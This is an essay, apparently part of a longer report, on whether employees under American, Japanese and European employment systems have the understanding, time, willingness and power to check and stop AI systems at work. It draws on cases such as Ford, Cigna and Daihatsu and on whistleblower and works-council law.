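Ford, the American car maker, is the clearest case of a company that found it still needed its experts. Over three years it has added 350 veteran engineers, some of them former employees and others from its suppliers (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*). They train junior engineers, correct AI tools that work badly, and run compulsory weekly reviews to find design faults before they reach the factory. A Ford executive quoted in FOX 2 Detroit's *Ford AI challenges* said the company had wrongly believed that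 giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a good car. The requirements left out what engineers had learned from many earlier models about how parts fail.

EMARKETER describes this as Ford rehiring engineers it had replaced with AI, which goes further than the evidence. In a statement published by Motor1, Ford said it had found the 350 engineers through "internal promotions or new talent", so some of them had never left. Ford's quality problems also can't all be due to AI. Recalls were costing it 4.8 billion dollars a year by mid-2024, presumably mostly for cars designed years earlier.

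Ford has since risen from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality. The veterans may deserve some of the credit, but Ford also uses AI cameras to inspect parts in 33 plants. It still expects warranty and material costs of more than a billion dollars this year. Ford could find 350 such engineers because it and its suppliers had spent decades training them. On the figures in the example, if the whole industry halved its intake of beginners now, a car maker would have a quarter fewer veterans to choose from in twenty years.

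## Who checks the work AI does, and who can object

Ford's veteran engineers catch faults because they know how parts fail and can raise problems at the company's weekly reviews. Checking AI's work similarly requires someone who understands the work well enough to see a mistake, has time to look for it, is willing to report it, and has the power to stop the system or get it changed. An insurer's best claims specialist will catch few errors if she has only ten seconds for each claim, and the ones she catches won't get fixed if she doesn't report them.

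No study compares how well firms check AI's work under different employment systems. The evidence covers each of these conditions separately and comes from experiments, surveys, legal texts and investigations of corporate scandals. Most of it predates AI agents.

### Understanding the work

Job security should help firms check AI's work, because long-serving employees know what a normal claim looks like, even if they lose practice once agents do the work. But experience only partly protects against accepting a wrong answer. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Germany, 27 radiologists assessed 50 breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the figure fell to about 20 per cent for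 the inexperienced and 46 per cent for the very experienced. An insurer that keeps checkers with twenty years' experience would probably catch more of an agent's mistakes than one that does not, but would still miss many.

Training could narrow the gap, but the OECD found that only 30 per cent of AI users in Japan had received company training to work with AI, the lowest share of eight countries. The share was 34.1 per cent among regular employees and 21.2 per cent among non-regular employees. Only 34.8 per cent of Japanese workers who use generative AI said their company had rules to help them use it properly, and about a third of those felt they understood the rules almost perfectly. Workers who don't know when the company expects them to check AI output are unlikely to check it consistently.

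### Time to check

Suppose the thirty checkers whose work the agent takes over each handled 60 simple claims a day, or 1,800 in total. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, each claim took seven and a half minutes. If a careful review of the agent's decision takes three minutes, the insurer needs twelve people to review every claim. If it keeps only three, they can either approve 600 claims each a day, at 45 seconds a claim, or take the full three minutes and check a quarter of the claims.

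An American insurer that dismisses all thirty employees saves 1.35 million euros a year after paying for the agent, as in the earlier example. Keeping twelve as reviewers reduces the saving to 630,000 euros, less than half as much. A Japanese insurer that has to keep all thirty, and has no other work for them, can assign twelve to reviewing at no extra cost. This is probably the best argument that lifetime employment improves oversight. The argument fails if the company moves the thirty to sales, as Mizuho intends to do with many of its clerks.

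Firms under strict dismissal rules do not always leave people more time. Iwatsuki describes Karen Jaehrling's case studies in seven European countries, including France, Germany and Spain, between 2015 and 2018. After banks in these studies introduced AI, they had fewer customer advisers, gave each one more customers and expected them to respond immediately.

The American health insurer Cigna is an extreme example of reviewers having too little time to check. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm picked out claims where the test did not match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payment for routine procedures. The doctors were qualified to judge the claims, but 1.2 seconds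 is not long enough to read a patient's file.

People often stop approving each step when they use AI agents. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that new users of its coding agent let it act without step-by-step approval in about a fifth of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than two-fifths. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may be supervising it differently rather than less. Programmers can notice mistakes more easily because faulty code often fails visibly, but when an agent wrongly refuses a customer's claim, the refusal looks like any other until the customer complains. No settled figure exists for how many agents one office worker can supervise, and it surely depends on how easy the agents' mistakes are to see.

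### Whether secure workers speak up

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people unhappy with an organisation can either leave or complain, and that those who can leave easily have less reason to complain. Richard Freeman and James Medoff applied this to the workplace in *What Do Unions Do?* (1984). Someone who reports a problem takes the risk alone, while all her colleagues share the benefit, so if her company can dismiss her at will, she does better to say nothing or find another job. A union that can protect her from arbitrary dismissal makes complaining safer. Freeman and Medoff found that union members resigned less often, as the theory predicts.

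By this argument, a Japanese claims checker should be more willing than an American one to report that an AI agent is refusing valid claims. But Hirschman also saw that a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave. A checker whose skills are worth much less at any other company cannot credibly threaten to leave. She may also spend the next twenty years working under people who remember her complaint and decide her promotions and transfers.

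The risk of missing a promotion could outweigh the protection from dismissal, as some invented figures show. Suppose an American checker who reports a problem has a one-in-five chance of being dismissed and would lose 30,000 euros in pay over the six months she needs to find an equally good job. Her expected loss is 6,000 euros. A Japanese checker has no risk of dismissal but a one-in-five chance of missing a promotion worth 5,000 euros a year for twenty years, so her expected loss is 20,000 euros. If the American needed two years to find a new job, however, her expected loss would rise to 24,000 euros. The comparison depends on how easily a dismissed worker can find a comparable job, which varies a great deal with age and occupation.

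### What Daihatsu's staff knew

The car maker Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary, shows how secure workers can stay silent for decades. In April 2023 it admitted cheating in side-collision tests. Staff had cut notches into the back of the plastic door trim on test cars so that it would not break into sharp edges. An independent committee then interviewed 147 people, collected survey answers from 3,642 employees, and found 174 further irregularities, the oldest from 1989 (Daihatsu third-party committee, 2023). In some tests, staff had set off the airbags with a timer because the control unit that should have triggered them was not ready. The irregularities involved 64 models, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023).

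The people who cheated were mostly test staff and their group leaders. With very few exceptions, the committee found no sign that more senior managers had ordered or tolerated it. It called the staff involved ordinary employees who felt they had no way out. Development schedules left no time for setbacks, and colleagues elsewhere in the company assumed that cars would pass. Staff cuts had left too few people who knew the certification rules. The managers above the testers did not understand the testing, so the testers saw no point in reporting problems to them.

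Daihatsu had an internal reporting system, and employees used it 1,968 times between January 2011 and June 2023. None of those reports revealed the cheating, which came to light after someone went to an outside body. The committee took this as evidence that employees did not trust the company to correct itself. In 2022 the office running the system passed about 60 per cent of the cases it investigated back to the department where the problem had arisen. It did not tell anonymous reporters what had happened to their reports, even when it could contact them.

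Staff were willing to object to the schedule, but they had no power to make the company wait. After errors in certification paperwork in 2019 and 2020, two departments said at a meeting with top management that they needed more time to build test cars identical to the production models. The company added two weeks but did not otherwise change the process.

Investigators described similar silence at other companies. IET EngX's *Toyota unit reveals it faked emissions data for 20 years* reports that engineers at Hino, a truck maker in the Toyota group, did not feel able to challenge their superiors. The committee that examined false accounts at the electronics group Toshiba in 2015 found a culture in which employees could not go against their superiors' wishes.

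These cases show that job security is not enough to make people speak up, but they do not establish that it keeps people quiet. Investigators only examine companies where something went wrong, and companies with other employment systems have had similar scandals. At the American bank Wells Fargo, staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened large numbers of accounts that customers had not asked for, and some said the bank dismissed them after they called its ethics line. Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests despite having one of the most powerful works councils in Germany.

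The Daihatsu committee did not blame lifetime employment either. It recommended moving more people between departments, because the crash-test specialists had worked in a closed group that nobody outside could check. Rotation is supposed to be a strength of Japanese companies, but this part of Daihatsu evidently had too little of it.

Checkers may find it easier to report an AI agent's mistake than to accuse a colleague of one. But a checker who says the agent should be switched off is criticising the decision of the manager who chose it and promised savings from it.

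### What protects an American who objects

Under at-will employment, protection depends on what the worker objects to. In most states, a checker could sue under the public-policy exception if the insurer dismissed her for refusing to sign claim denials that she believed broke state insurance law. If she says only that the AI agent makes too many mistakes, or that 45 seconds is too short to check a claim, the insurer can lawfully dismiss her. Federal labour law gives some protection to employees who complain together about their working conditions, even without a union, but it does not cover supervisors.

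Federal whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report particular offences. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, covers employees who report shareholder fraud at listed companies. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress later extended Sarbanes-Oxley to subsidiaries.

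Employees of AI companies have complained that whistleblower laws do not cover dangers that are still legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and the real reason for a dismissal can be hard to prove when an employer is free to choose its reasons.

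The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan bill introduced in the Senate in May 2025, had not passed by July 2026. It would protect employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Reports to a superior would count. A dismissed employee would have to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal, and could get her job back with double back pay.

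Gitau and colleagues support the bill but identify several gaps, three of which would matter in a claims office. An employee who reports a danger must also show that the company failed to respond appropriately, but the bill does not define an appropriate response. It does not cover breaches of state law, and American insurance regulation is mostly state law, so a report that an AI agent is unlawfully refusing claims might not qualify. It also does not protect someone who refuses an order she believes is illegal, so a checker could report a batch of refused claims but would have no protection under the bill for declining to sign it.

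Other measures are narrower or less advanced. California's AI safety law protects some employees of companies that develop the most powerful models, though late amendments reduced who qualifies (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). It does not cover a company that only uses AI to settle claims. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announces a bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at businesses under the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, which has only limited authority over insurers.

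### What protects a Japanese employee who objects

A regular employee in Japan needs whistleblower law less, because Article 16 of the Labor Contracts Act stops her employer from dismissing her merely for saying that an AI agent works badly. Article 16 gives less help to an agency worker whose contract is about to end.

The law has just become stricter for reports of actual offences. Amendments to the Whistleblower Protection Act that took effect on 1 December 2026 forbid companies to obstruct reports or search for the person who made one, according to a notice from Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency (2025). A government outline of the act, *公益通報者保護法（平成16年法律第122号）の概要* (2026), explains that courts will presume any dismissal or disciplinary measure within a year of a report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Gitau and colleagues want the American bill to include a similar presumption,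 but for 90 days. In Japan, a manager who dismisses or disciplines someone for reporting can be imprisoned for up to six months, and the company can be fined up to 30 million yen.

The presumption does not cover transfers, the easiest way for a large Japanese company to punish an employee it cannot dismiss. The act forbids retaliatory transfers too, but an employee posted to a distant branch has to prove that the transfer was retaliation. The act also covers only conduct that carries a criminal or administrative penalty under one of about 500 laws, and an AI agent that undervalues claims through bad judgement may break none of them.

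The law requires firms with more than 300 staff to have an internal reporting system, and 91.5 per cent of those that responded to a Consumer Affairs Agency survey (2024) had one, compared with 46.9 per cent of smaller firms. Daihatsu's experience suggests that having a system doesn't ensure that it works. At Japan Post, a case in Fukuoka that led to civil and criminal proceedings badly damaged employees' trust in the reporting system. A committee that reviewed the group's reporting channels (2021) found that staff still doubted the company would protect them, and that the company had taken no fundamental steps to change this.

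### The power to stop or change a system

Few employees anywhere can switch off their employer's software, but a company can give them a similar power. Workers on Toyota's assembly lines pull a cord when they see a defect, and the line stops if the team cannot fix it in time. When Toyota and General Motors ran a joint factory in California from 1984, its American workers used the cord too. The factory's union agreement promised to avoid layoffs except in severe economic difficulty, and Toyota's managers considered job security an essential part of the system. This suggests that job security and the power to interrupt work reinforce each other, although the factory also had new management and careful training. An insurer under either employment system could let any checker pause an AI agent's work on one type of claim until a specialist had looked at it.

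In Germany, employees have legal power through works councils. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer must inform and consult the council when it plans to use AI in work processes, and it needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. Since 2021, a council that has to assess AI has been entitled to an outside expert at the employer's expense without having to prove that it needs one, though the two sides must still agree on the terms.

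A claims agent would usually come under the monitoring rule, because its records show who approved which claim and how quickly. The council could therefore refuse to let the insurer rank checkers by speed, which would remove one source of pressure to approve claims unread. The council could not veto the agent for refusing too many valid claims. The right exists to protect employees, so customers benefit only indirectly.

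Works councils have had mixed results when using their legal rights over workplace monitoring. Virginia Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady studied call-centre work at telecoms companies in Germany and Norway and found that employee representatives had used their legal rights to limit how managers monitored individuals with AI tools. In Hamburg, by contrast, a works council failed in January 2024 to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. Staff used their own accounts, so the employer could not see what they did, and the court found no monitoring that required the council's agreement. Fewer than a tenth of eligible German workplaces, mainly large ones, have a works council, which leaves many employees without one.

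Japanese companies with unions usually discuss new technology in regular meetings between managers and union representatives, known as joint consultation. Custom and union agreements govern these meetings, and no statute gives employees a veto over software. Consultation can still influence decisions, as when the union at company J obtained AI training for everyone. But most Japanese employees have no union, and judging by OECD figures, their employers seldom consult them.

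| Share of AI users who say that | Japan, 2024 | Highest country, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Their employer consults workers on new technology | 42% | 70% (Germany) |
| Their company trained them to work with AI | 30% | 69% (Ireland) |
| They trust their employer to use only safe AI | 66% | 86% (United States) |

The gap is wider when employees who don't use AI are included. In finance, 16.3 per cent of employees in Japan said their employer consulted workers, compared with 49.1 per cent in the seven other countries. Japanese employers also consult regular staff more often than non-regular staff, and younger AI users more often than older ones, who presumably include many of the people who know the work best.

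The trust figures should not count as evidence of good oversight. American AI users trust their employers most, even though they are the easiest to fire. People may also trust a system because nobody has told them about its errors.

JILPT asked 733 Japanese workplaces with 30 or more employees why they had not discussed new technology with staff. Of these, 27.4 per cent said the decision was not particularly important, and 25.2 per cent considered it a matter for management. The survey describes workplaces at the start of 2023, before most firms had encountered AI agents, and some might answer differently about a system that could take over an office's work. But a union that hears about an agent only after the company has bought it has little chance to ask who will check the agent's decisions.

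### European rules on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest attempt to require firms by law to provide proper oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use a "high-risk" AI system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The organisations must monitor the system, and must suspend it and tell the authorities if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Before using such a system on workers, employers must inform them and their representatives.

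These duties match the conditions for oversight fairly well. Competence and training cover understanding, and authority covers the power to intervene. "Support" could include enough time, though the article sets no limit on how many decisions one person may review. The article does not address willingness, but the act separately extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act.

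Firms do not yet have to comply with the European Union's duties for high-risk AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also weakened a duty that already applied to every firm using AI. Firms previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. Legislators justified these changes by saying that technical standards were late and that the stricter duty burdened small firms.

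Many uses of AI will stay outside the high-risk rules even after 2027. The stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For insurers, the list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but does not name claims settlement. So the insurer's claims agent would probably not count as high-risk, but software that assigned claims to checkers based on their past performance probably would. Keeping a person in the process does not exempt a listed system, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines.

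The act entitles workers' representatives to information about high-risk systems used on employees, but doesn't give them a veto. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that countries and collective agreements can give employees stronger rights, so German works councils keep theirs. Before December 2027, a Danish or Dutch checker who wants to challenge the claims agent has to rely on national law, her union or her employer's rules. For that agent, the same will probably be true afterwards.
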